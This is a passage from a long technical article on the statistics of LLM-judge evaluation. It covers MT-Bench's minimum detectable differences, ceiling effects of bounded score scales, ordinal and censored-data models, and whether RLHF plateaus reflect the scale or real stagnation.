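Anand calls this limit a "ceiling", but it comes from disagreement among judges and would exist even if every mark lay between 4 and 6. The top of the mark scale is a separate problem, though it can lower the reliability limit. If good systems crowd together near 10, V(s) shrinks, and the same disagreement among judges makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. Adding judges raises reliability but doesn't allow marks above 10. If a second judge also gives a 10 to each of the 128 answers that earned one model a 10, that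 model's scores on those answers still have no room to rise.

### The detectable difference on MT-Bench

To estimate the terms in the formula, Anand collected about 350,000 judgments on four sets of prompts. For MT-Bench, 42 systems (14 chat models, from 2024-era to current ones, each with three sets of instructions) answered 42 of the 80 questions. Nine judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, using a general rubric for overall quality instead of MT-Bench's own prompt.

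Scoring the same answer repeatedly separates run-to-run noise from a judge's stable reaction to the answer. The service Anand used to reach the judges had stored earlier replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeat requests returned an exact copy. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

With one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference on MT-Bench prompts was 0.63 points for 30 prompts and 0.54 for all 80, on Anand's 0-to-5 scale. MT-Bench's own scale spans nine points, so 0.54 corresponds to about 0.97 on that scale. The best and worst of the 42 systems were only 1.09 points apart on the 0-to-5 scale, about twice the difference that 80 prompts could detect.

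Anand's estimates are 0.044 for V(s), 0.286 for V(sp) and 0.267 for V(spj), and the other reported results imply about 0.029 for V(sj) and about 0.117 for V(e). With 80 prompts and one judge, the error terms are 0.0036 for V(sp), 0.0293 for V(sj), 0.0033 for V(spj) and 0.0015 for V(e), which add up to 0.0377. Multiplying by 2, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.54. The system-by-judge term, V(sj), accounts for more than three-quarters of the error variance.

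In the table below, Anand reports the figures of 0.63 and 0.54, and the others follow from the same formula and estimates.

| Prompts | Judges | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) | Equivalent on MT-Bench's 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

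Doubling the number of prompts from 80 to 160 takes as many judge calls as adding a second judge, but it lowers the smallest detectable difference far less. Even with unlimited prompts, one judge would be unable to detect differences below 0.47. Anand found that the best way to divide 120 judge calls on MT-Bench was to use 30 prompts and four judges, with a single run each.

The score differences quoted earlier in this reference look less secure against a threshold of 0.97. Vicuna-13B's lead of 3.78 over LLaMA-13B is well above the threshold, and GPT-4's lead of 1.05 over GPT-3.5 is only slightly above it. The rise of 0.23 from Qwen2-72B to Qwen2.5-72B is less than a quarter of it.

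The threshold is also larger than the gain still possible for some strong models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.35, so even a flawless successor could gain only 0.65, which would be indistinguishable from noise in a comparison with one judge. This argument is rough because Anand's formula assumes errors of the same size all along the scale. When nearly all marks are 10, they have less room to vary, so the errors may be smaller. The judge and its prompt are also different.

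Anand estimated the reliability limit for one judge on MT-Bench at 0.600, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.72. At 0.600, 40% of the variation among systems' averages would depend on which judge the researcher used, even with unlimited prompts. Researchers often ask for a reliability of at least 0.8, which would take 25 judges with 30 prompts and three runs.

That estimate depends heavily on which judges are in the pool. The nine included an older model, a duplicate of another judge served through a different provider, and one that Anand chose because it was weak. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798 (interval 0.68 to 0.87), and five judges were enough to reach 0.8. Anand treats this as the main result. Both limits are for a single judge, and the size of the pool affects only how much disagreement the estimate includes.

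The minimum detectable difference of 0.54 comes from the nine-judge pool, so it is probably too high for a good current judge. If the other variances stayed the same, a reliability limit of 0.798 would imply a minimum of about 0.39, or 0.70 on MT-Bench's scale. The general rubric also makes the figures somewhat too high. In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers lowered the minimum detectable difference at 30 prompts from 0.61 to 0.56.

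Other choices in the study make MT-Bench look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Giving the same model different instructions produced 55.7% of the variation among the 42 systems. Most benchmark users want to compare models, and when Anand treated the model, rather than the system, as the thing being measured, the nine-judge reliability limit fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

The systems also covered a wide range of ability. Differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in MT-Bench marks across all 42 systems, but only 2.8% among ten current frontier models. Across all four prompt sets, a single judge would rank two neighboring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Using three judges hardly improved this.

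### Published gains on MT-Bench

Anand then checked whether the improvements that researchers report are large enough to detect. A search found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320 of them, and 227 of those used a judge to compare systems. Sixty of the 227 reported their main improvement as a difference in marks that Anand could convert to a 0-to-5 scale, and 17 of the 60 used MT-Bench.

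The median MT-Bench improvement was 0.17 points on the converted scale, or about 0.31 out of ten. All 17 improvements were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference at 80 prompts. Nine of the papers gave their own number of prompts, and their improvements were still below the threshold when it was recalculated for each paper.

The 17 methods may still have produced real improvements, because one comparison with one judge isn't enough to tell whether a gap below the threshold is real or noise. Some gains might pass a threshold based only on current judges, although the median of 0.17 is also less than half of that threshold, 0.39. But the 0.54 threshold is already lower than researchers would normally use to plan a study. If two systems truly differed by exactly 0.54, random error would push the measured gap below 0.54 about half the time. To detect a difference four times out of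 five, the true gap would have to be about 0.77, or nearly 1.4 on MT-Bench.

A more serious objection is that Anand's threshold may be too high for two versions of the same model. The formula treats the systems as independent draws from the whole collection, and so assumes that a judge's bias towards one is unrelated to its bias towards the other. But two checkpoints from one RLHF run often write in a similar style. A judge that favours that style would reward both, and much of the bias would cancel when their scores are compared. The objection is weaker when training changes the style, for example by making answers longer, because judges may disagree about that change. Anand's data cannot show whether the threshold is too high for RLHF checkpoints, because the 42 systems were finished models with different instructions, not successive checkpoints.

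Anand generated two independent sets of answers from the same system, so that the true difference was zero, and found that the most common evaluation method falsely detected a difference only 2.5% of the time. But a judge's preference for a system's style would affect both sets equally, so this check could not reveal errors caused by such preferences.

Papers often omit the information readers need to do a calculation like this themselves. Only 19.8% of the papers with a judged comparison stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, and 45.8% reported any measure of uncertainty. The study gives the number of papers behind these percentages as 227 in the text but 92 in a table caption. It is a single-author preprint with data available on request, and its main panel of judges includes models from only two companies. The algebra for the reliability limit is standard, but the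 estimates for MT-Bench need independent replication.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A panel of LLM judges can become highly consistent without agreeing with human raters. Anand tested this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by human experts. Increasing the number of judges from one to nine and the number of articles from 10 to 50 raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, which is close to perfect.

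Agreement with the experts improved less. Anand measured it with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. Tau rose from 0.596 to 0.710, which means the share of pairs in the experts' order rose from about 80% to about 85%. Adding more judging after that didn't improve it. The larger panel was no better at finding the experts' three favourite systems out of 16. It recovered between 23% and 32% of them in every version of the test, compared with 18.8% for random guessing. The exact figures may not apply to chat, because SummEval is an old summarisation task and Anand used only one of its quality ratings.

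The Arena-Hard post reports a similar result for chat prompts. As a judge, Claude 3 Opus separated almost as many pairs of models as GPT-4 Turbo did (83.7% versus 87.4% separability), but its agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes, was much lower (66.7% versus 89.1%).

Averaging repeated calls to one judge has the same weakness. In the essay experiments, Sunkavalli found that it made the judge's score more stable but no more accurate. Two judges whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging would make each judge's score more precise but would not remove that difference.

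Different judges can also share a bias, and agreement caused by that bias still raises reliability. On the public benchmarks that Anand tested, answer length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Longer answers are sometimes more useful, so not all of this variance is error, but a panel that consistently overvalued length would look more reliable because of it.

Human raters would not necessarily detect smaller differences than LLM judges. On SummEval, Anand calculated the ratio of how much raters disagreed about particular systems to how much the systems differed overall. This ratio was between 0.07 and 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, and two LLM judges gave scores as reproducible as three experts' scores. A small group of human raters may therefore be too noisy to confirm a gain of a few tenths of a point.

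## How a bounded scale flattens a rising curve

When developers test successive versions of a chat model during training, the judge's average scores form a curve. If scores cannot exceed 10, a rising curve must eventually level off, even if the model keeps improving at the same rate. A plateau alone therefore does not show that training has stopped helping. Statisticians describe this effect by separating the score from latent quality, an unbounded quantity that they assume the score reflects.

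Let θ (theta) be a model's latent quality, and let S(θ) be the average mark a judge would give it on a scale from 1 to 10. A simple curve with the right limits is:

S(θ) = 1 + 9/(1 + e^(−θ))

The mark approaches 1 when θ is very low and 10 when θ is very high. The curve is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to MT-Bench marks. Its shape comes from the Rasch model, a model from exam theory that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) sets out. In this model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))). Suppose a judge starts every answer at 1 and adds a point for each of nine checks the answer passes. If all nine checks have a difficulty of 0, the average mark is S(θ).

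| Latent quality θ | Share of checks passed, p | Average mark | Gain from one more unit of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.50 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 7.58 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.93 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 9.57 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 9.84 | |

The model improves by the same amount each time, but the fourth improvement adds only about an eighth as many points as the first. Anand measured a minimum detectable difference of about one point on MT-Bench with one judge. The first two gains exceed that, but the third is only 0.65, and the third and fourth together are only 0.91. A developer who tested all five versions would probably report two improvements followed by a plateau.

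The curve also gives a rough estimate of how much a published gain might understate the underlying improvement. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.23 points higher than Qwen2-72B. On this curve, the same improvement would have added 0.74 points to a model that started at 5.50.

### Noise near the top

Comparing every step with a fixed threshold of one point exaggerates the problem, because marks also vary less near the top. Marks between 1 and 10 with an average of m have a variance of at most (10 − m)(m − 1), which is 20.25 when m is 5.5 and 4.25 when m is 9.5.

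In the example with nine checks, if an answer passes or fails each check independently, the variance of a mark is 9p(1 − p). Between θ = 1 and θ = 3, the standard deviation roughly halves, from 1.33 to 0.64. The slope of the curve, which is also 9p(1 − p), falls faster, from 1.77 to 0.41 points per unit of θ.

The number of prompts needed to detect a small gain is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the slope, which here is 1/(9p(1 − p)). Detecting the same gain therefore takes about 4.4 times as many prompts at θ = 3 as at θ = 1. For a gain of 0.2 in latent quality, the expected measured gap reaches the 95% threshold with about 110 prompts around θ = 1 and about 470 around θ = 3. If the noise had stayed at its θ = 1 level, the number of prompts needed around θ = 3 would be about 2,050.

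Real marks can be much noisier than this. If a model averages 9.5 by earning mostly tens and a few ones, its marks have nine times the variance of those with the same average in the nine-check example, so it would need nine times as many prompts. The ratio of 4.4 between the two levels of quality would still hold if all its marks were ones and tens.

These calculations leave out the judge's stable preferences, the largest source of error in Anand's estimates for MT-Bench. The effect of such a preference may also shrink near the top of the scale. If a judge's liking for bulleted lists has the same effect as a fixed increase in θ, the flatter curve shrinks that bonus as much as it shrinks a real improvement, so the bias would be no larger relative to the gain than before. Anand's formula assumes a constant error size, so it cannot show whether this happens.

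### Thresholds between marks

Nine equally hard checks are a crude picture of how a judge chooses a mark. Threshold models start from a more flexible assumption. The judge forms an impression of an answer on a continuous scale, and the mark depends on which thresholds the impression passes. In the ordered probit model, impressions vary around θ in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The graded response model usually replaces the normal distribution with a logistic one, which has a similar shape. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply the logistic version to LLM judges:

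P(mark is at least k) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the latent quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring at least k, and α is how steeply that chance rises with quality around that point. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine thresholds, β₂ to β₁₀, and the expected score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of scoring at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10.

If α is 1 and all nine thresholds are at 0, this formula reproduces the worked curve, but for a judge that gives only ones and tens. A judge with thresholds spread evenly from −4 to 4 would give the same five models average marks of 5.50, 6.48, 7.43, 8.31 and 9.04. The gains between successive models shrink only from 0.98 to 0.73. Two further improvements would add 0.50 and 0.27, so this judge also flattens the curve, but only for better models.

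Scores can also plateau below the top of the scale because of how the thresholds are spaced. If moving from 8 to 9 takes a much bigger improvement than moving from 7 to 8, scores will stall at 8 with two points of the scale unused. The many-facet Rasch model in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows unequal spacing. It also subtracts prompt difficulty and judge severity from latent quality. On the worked curve, prompts that were one unit harder would lower the θ = 3 model's score from 9.57 to 8.93, and its next improvement would add 0.65 points instead of 0.26.

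Real judges do not always differ by a simple shift in severity. In the *CyclicJudge* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen2.5-7B at 5.99, while Gemini 3 Flash scored it at 7.16. Claude scored Gemini 3 Flash at 8.68. If both judges followed the worked curve and differed only in severity, Gemini should have scored itself at about 9.19, but it gave itself 9.88. Gemini also scored GPT-5.2 higher than the curve predicts, so bias toward its own answers is not the whole explanation. Claude may require more than Gemini does for each of the highest marks. Because of these differences, the exact numbers from the worked curve should not be used to correct real scores.

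Fitting thresholds to a judge's marks is one way to find the spacing, but it works only for marks the judge uses. Choi and colleagues give the example of a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. The data then determine only two of the four thresholds, and not the one where a 2 would begin.

Some marks may also have no clear range of their own. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that some thresholds for LLM raters came out in the wrong order on its fitted scales. In a Rasch-type model, this means that at least one mark is not the most likely choice at any level of the quality being rated. The Insult and Status scales each had one disordered threshold, and merging one or two neighbouring marks would probably have fixed them. Agreement among the raters was still high on most scales, so agreement alone does not show that every mark has its own range.

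### Averages that shrink or reverse a difference

An average treats every one-mark step as equal, so it can shrink the difference between two models, as on the worked curve. It can also reverse the difference when one model varies more than the other.

Suppose that on a scale with no upper limit, every answer from model A would score 9, while half of model B's answers would score 13 and half would score 7. Model B's average would be 10, one point higher than A's. On a scale that stops at 10, B's best answers lose three points each and its worst lose nothing, so its average falls to 8.5 and A appears better. Doubling the number of prompts would not correct this ranking, but it would make the ranking look more certain.

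Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at every article in three psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert", and found that all those with ordinal data had analysed the marks as if they were ordinary measurements. They showed that this practice can produce three kinds of error. Two groups with equal latent averages can get different average marks, groups with different latent averages can get equal marks, and the order of two groups can reverse. When they compared star ratings of two films, a t test (a standard comparison of averages) favoured one film and an ordered probit model strongly favoured the other.

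Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging over many questions did not reduce the problem, which matters for MT-Bench because its score is such an average. They also found no sure way to detect these errors from an analysis that treats the marks as ordinary numbers. In a tutorial, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list unequal latent variances as one reason such analyses fail.

These examples show that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur among chat models. The answers from two checkpoints of the same training run may well vary in quality by similar amounts, in which case the average scores would understate the difference between the checkpoints but keep their order. A reversal is more plausible if training makes a model more consistent, or if it improves the best answers but leaves occasional severe failures.

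An ordered model can use the whole distribution of marks, not just the average, but it can't recover information the marks don't contain. If a chat model gets 10 on every turn, the fit keeps improving as its estimated quality rises, so there is no finite best estimate. A Bayesian version, which adds a prior assumption about likely values, would give a finite estimate, but the prior would largely determine it.

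### Treating a 10 as "at least 10"

Another approach is to treat the highest mark as incomplete information, which economists and medical researchers call censored data. For example, if a patient is still alive when a five-year study ends, researchers know only that the patient's survival time is at least five years. Censoring differs from truncation, in which researchers discard the values beyond the limit. *Robustness of statistical methods* makes this distinction in describing the Tobit model, the usual regression method for censored data.

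If z is the latent score of an answer and the limit is 10, the Tobit model assumes:

mark = z if z is below 10, and mark = 10 if z is 10 or more

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, assume that the latent scores follow a normal distribution. Their method finds the average and spread that make the observed data most likely. It uses the height of the normal curve at each mark below 10, and the probability of a latent score of 10 or higher for each mark of 10. Wang and Li note that ignoring a ceiling underestimates both the average and the variance.

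If every answer improves slightly, the average mark rises by that improvement multiplied by the share of answers still below 10. For a chat model that already gets 10 on 80% of turns, the average mark rises by only a fifth of the improvement. This result follows from the assumption about the limit and does not require the normal distribution.

Whether that assumption fits depends on the question. Wang and Li distinguish a maximum that stands in for a higher true score from one that is itself the true score. On the MT-Bench question about f(2), where the answer is 0, a clear and correct reply may deserve a 10 with nothing left to improve. A Tobit model would wrongly treat that 10 as standing in for a higher true score. The assumption fits the Hawaii blog post better, since a writer could keep improving a post that the judge already gives full marks.

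Judge scores also fit the censored model's other assumptions poorly. The model treats marks below 10 as exact measurements, although judges give whole numbers and may space them unevenly. If a judge avoids the top mark and gives 9 to excellent answers, the model counts very few scores as censored and does not correct the crowding at 9. A normal distribution also does not fit the scores of a chat model that gets 10 on 128 turns and 5 on the other 32. The method would have to infer the quality of the 128 answers from the 32 that did badly. An ordered model with free thresholds suits whole-number marks better, but it too needs an assumption about quality beyond the last threshold.

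In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of the 4,059 mood ratings after class were at the maximum of 7. The estimated effect of a child's mood before class on these ratings was 0.28 in a multilevel model and 0.63 in a Tobit model. The ceiling probably explains only part of the difference. For normally distributed data, censoring 28.8% of the ratings would reduce an effect of about 0.39 to 0.28. The rest may come from other differences between the two models, such as how they handle repeated ratings from the same child.

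The simulation study *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* concludes that Tobit models can recover effects under specific assumptions, but that a measure without a ceiling is preferable. Such a measure is also preferable for chat models, because it can record how good the answers that a 10-point scale marks 10 are, which a statistical correction can only estimate.

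### Jumps and plateaus created by the metric

Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and which appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

The paper's main example is arithmetic. Language models write text in small units called tokens. If an answer has five tokens, each has a probability q of being correct, and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is correct is q⁵. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Equal improvements in q add more and more points, and the early scores may come out as zero on a small test. A bounded judge scale has the opposite effect near the top, where equal improvements in θ add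 fewer and fewer points and the later gains may come out as zero on a small test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by rescoring fixed outputs from GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance even on the strict measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, which required either an exact match or the right multiple-choice option.

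Their evidence was strong because each output had a known correct answer, which let them score the same outputs in another way. A blog post has no correct answer to check against. Rescoring old chat answers with a different judge or scale may reveal differences that the original scores missed, but it can also introduce a new judge's preferences.

Later work disputes how much the explanation accounts for. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions during training. Performance began to improve once the training loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. That level was the same whether performance was measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous measures.

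The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. So a scoring rule can create a jump, but some jumps may remain under other rules. A plateau in judge scores should also be checked under other scoring rules, because it could mean either that a bounded scale is hiding improvement or that the models have stopped improving.

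### Latent quality has no natural unit

The main objection to the worked curve is that it assumes what is in dispute. The steps from θ = 0 to θ = 4 are equal only because the example defines them that way. Quality could instead be defined as p, the share of checks passed. The average mark, 1 + 9p, would then rise in a straight line with quality, and the gains from each of the five models to the next would be 0.231, 0.150, 0.072 and 0.029. On that definition, the scale is accurate and progress slowed. Both definitions predict exactly the same marks, so collecting more marks cannot decide between them.

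Fitting a graded response model to the marks alone does not establish that equal steps in θ are equal improvements. Doubling every θ and every threshold while halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choi and colleagues fix the unit by assuming that latent quality has a standard deviation of 1 among the answers being judged, so the size of a unit depends on which answers are in the set. Stretching one part of the θ scale more than another would also leave the probabilities unchanged if the logistic curve, which is a convenient choice, were changed to match.

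Either definition can be reasonable, depending on what the model is for. From θ = 3 to θ = 4, the share of failed checks falls from 4.7% to 1.8%, which removes about 62% of the remaining failures. The step from 0 to 1 removes 46%. A company that sends answers to customers without reading them might value the later step as much as the earlier one, while someone who wants a first draft of a blog post might hardly notice the later step. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no studies measuring whether human judgement has thresholds.

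A claim of steady improvement therefore needs a measure outside the judge's scale, such as the time an editor spends correcting the answers. If the editing time for a fixed set of requests fell from 50 hours to 40, 30 and then 20 over successive versions, while the judge's average rose by 1.35, 0.65 and 0.26, the score would be flattening an improvement that was steady in hours saved. The outside measure has to track the quality the developer cares about, and it must not be close to a limit of its own. RLHF curves need the same outside evidence before anyone can attribute their flat stretches to the scale.

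Researchers can still demonstrate a ceiling effect without agreeing on a unit of quality. If careful readers reliably prefer a new model's answers to the old model's, but the judge gives both sets 10 out of 10, the scores don't reflect a real difference. The readers' preference shows that quality kept improving, but not that it improved as fast as before.

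## Whether RLHF plateaus come from the scale

If judge scales were the main reason that RLHF seems to stop working, plateaus would appear mostly on judge-scored benchmarks, at scores close to the maximum. The same models would still improve on tests with checkable answers, such as maths problems. But a large study from December 2024 found that gains levelled off on maths and programming tests as well.

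### Plateaus on tests without a judge

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models to find out how much RLHF benefits from extra computing power. Most runs started from GLM4-9B, a chat model with 9 billion parameters that they had first trained on example answers. They varied the size of the reward model, the amount of training data and the number of answers the chat model wrote for each training prompt (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16). Writing more answers per prompt takes more computing power but gives PPO, the learning algorithm, more answers to compare. In separate runs, they used chat models with up to 200 billion parameters.

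The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter chat model with a 32-billion-parameter reward model.

| Test | Before RLHF | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.2% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 32.6% | 33.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0% | 24.3% | 25.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.3% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
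| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.4% | 70.4% | 69.4% |

Training with four answers per prompt raised the MATH score by 5.3 points, and using 16 answers lowered it by 0.2. No other test gained more than 0.7 points from the extra answers. Scores levelled off less sharply with a smaller reward model, where MATH still rose from 51.4% to 52.8%. None of these tests uses an LLM judge. The model still got about half or more of the questions wrong on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, so it had plenty of room to improve.

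Hou and colleagues also tested having the reward model pick the best of several answers. On average over MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K, picking from more answers raised scores much more than training with more answers did. So the tests had room for higher scores, and the chat model could already write better answers some of the time. The limit was in the training, not the tests, because training failed to make the model write those better answers reliably.

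The same split appeared with longer training. As the chat model trained on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward rose steadily, but its results on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

Larger chat models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model but only 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter one. The bounded scale could contribute to this difference, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and larger models start higher. The smaller model started at an average of about 32%. On the logistic curve used earlier for judge scores, the same improvement would shrink to 1.9 points for a model that started at about 88%. A 2024 chat model is very unlikely to have averaged 88% on tests that included GPQA, so the bounded scale probably explains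 only part of the difference.

The study's only judge-scored test was *AlignBench* (2023), a set of 683 Chinese queries on which an LLM judge scores one answer at a time. Hou and colleagues left out the maths and reasoning questions to focus on general chat. Scores for related models suggest that GLM4-9B was not close to the scale's upper limit. In *ChatGLM* (2024), a finished chat version of the same model scored 7.01 overall and averaged about 7.5 on the six categories other than maths and logic. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 8.0 on those six, so the judge could give higher scores. Hou and colleagues trained their own chat version of GLM4-9B, whose scores may have differed.

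AlignBench scores also fell significantly when the number of answers per prompt reached 16. A ceiling can hide an improvement, but it could make an improvement look like a decline only if training made the quality of answers more uneven and many answers were already near the maximum score. The larger reward model also did worse on AlignBench than the smaller one. Hou and colleagues suggest that it had learned noise in the human preference data, but did not test this.

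The study tested RLHF as developers practised it in 2024, so later methods may not show the same plateaus. But a ceiling on judge scores cannot explain most of the plateaus in the study.

### The same models with two kinds of score

Hou and colleagues had only one measure of chat quality, so they could not check whether AlignBench was missing improvements. Several papers from 2024 allow a better check because, for the same models, they report both MT-Bench scores and win rates against a baseline model.

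These papers mostly use methods related to RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reinforcement-learning step. The papers also compare models before and after training, or over a few rounds, rather than tracking scores through a long training run. They can show whether MT-Bench misses a change that another measure detects, but not how often this happens in RLHF.

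In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared a new variant of DPO of the same name with eight other methods. They started some runs from models they had trained on public example answers ("base" in the table below) and others from finished chat models ("instruct"). In a later experiment, they used a stronger reward model to choose the preferred and rejected answers.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B score its own answers. They used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO, then repeated the process with the improved model.

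| Model and training | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, SimPO | 4.8 → 6.0 | 6.3 → 7.3 | 8.4% → 21.5% | 1.3% → 16.6% |
| Llama 3 8B base, SimPO | 5.2 → 6.6 | 6.6 → 7.7 | 6.2% → 22.0% | 3.3% → 23.4% |
| Mistral 7B instruct, SimPO | 6.2 → 6.6 | 7.5 → 7.6 | 17.1% → 32.1% | 12.6% → 21.0% |
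| Llama 3 8B instruct, SimPO | 6.9 → 7.0 | 8.1 → 8.0 | 26.0% → 44.7% | 22.3% → 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct, SimPO with stronger reward model | 6.9 → 7.0 | 8.1 → 8.0 | 26.0% → 53.7% | 22.3% → 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding, rounds 1 to 3 | – | 6.78 → 7.25 | 9.94% → 20.44% | – |

The AlpacaEval figures for SimPO are corrected for answer length, and those for self-rewarding training are not.

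For the two base models, MT-Bench scores and win rates both rose substantially. For Llama 3 8B instruct, the win rates rose by 18.7 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, while its MT-Bench score hardly changed. These win-rate increases are far too large to be sampling noise. On Arena-Hard, the 95% interval was 20.3% to 23.9% before training and 32.0% to 35.9% after. The choice of judge does not explain the contrast either, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval comparisons and also gave the MT-Bench scores of 6.9 and 7.0.

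Meng and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench has "poor separability across different methods". They thought the small differences between methods might be random, probably because the benchmark has few questions and scores answers one at a time. They did not mention a ceiling. Across the nine methods, Llama 3 8B instruct scored between 7.9 and 8.3 with GPT-4 as judge, while its AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. The method with the best MT-Bench score had the fourth-best win rate.

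An average of 7.0 seems too low for a ceiling effect, and a rough calculation supports this. SimPO multiplied the odds of winning on AlpacaEval by 4.3 for Llama 3 base and by 2.3 for Llama 3 instruct, and the base model's MT-Bench score rose by 1.4 points. If latent quality increased in proportion to the log odds, the logistic curve would predict a gain of about 0.7 points for the instruct model, but Meng and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.1.

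But an average of 7 can hide a ceiling in some categories. After the third round of self-rewarding training, Llama 2 70B averaged 7.25 on MT-Bench, with 4.17 in maths, coding and reasoning and 9.10 in the other five categories. If Llama 3 8B instruct had a similar split, averaging about 9 in those five categories, and SimPO improved only them, the curve would predict a gain of about 0.2 points, much closer to the actual result. Meng and colleagues give only overall averages, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

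Worse maths may also have cancelled out better chat answers in the MT-Bench average. SimPO lowered Llama 3 8B instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.7% to 50.7%. A quarter of MT-Bench's questions cover maths and coding, whereas AlpacaEval consists of everyday requests. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 base also lost about 15 points on GSM8K while its MT-Bench score rose by 1.4.

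The self-rewarding results give less support to the idea that MT-Bench hides progress. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.23 in the second round and 0.24 in the third, while win rate rose by 5.4 and 5.1 points. The five highest-scoring categories gained more than the other three (0.55 compared with 0.34), although they were closer to 10. But each round's MT-Bench gain was about a quarter of the 0.97 points that Anand estimated one judge can reliably detect, so a developer with only those scores could reasonably have reported no clear improvement.

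### Rising win rates without better answers

The win rates could also be the misleading measure. Judges may prefer longer answers or a particular style, so a model can win more comparisons without becoming more useful. In that case, the flat MT-Bench score would be more accurate.

Longer answers could account for some of the gains. During self-rewarding training, the average answer became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues say this may have affected the results. They also found that win rates did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning. In the *SimPO* experiments, answers from Mistral 7B base doubled in length on AlpacaEval. The benchmark's length correction should remove much, but not necessarily all, of this advantage.

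Longer answers cannot explain the gains for Llama 3 8B instruct, because its answers became about 5% shorter on AlpacaEval and 15% shorter on Arena-Hard. Length also does not seem to explain the result in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), where three rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate to 50.5% without making its answers much longer.

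Style is harder to rule out. Meng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what language people speak in Argentina. A version of Llama 3 trained from the base model answers in one sentence, while the instruct version adds a numbered list on the grammar, slang and pronunciation of Argentine Spanish. The researchers consider the longer answer better formatted and more detailed, but a user who only wanted to know the language might prefer the shorter one.

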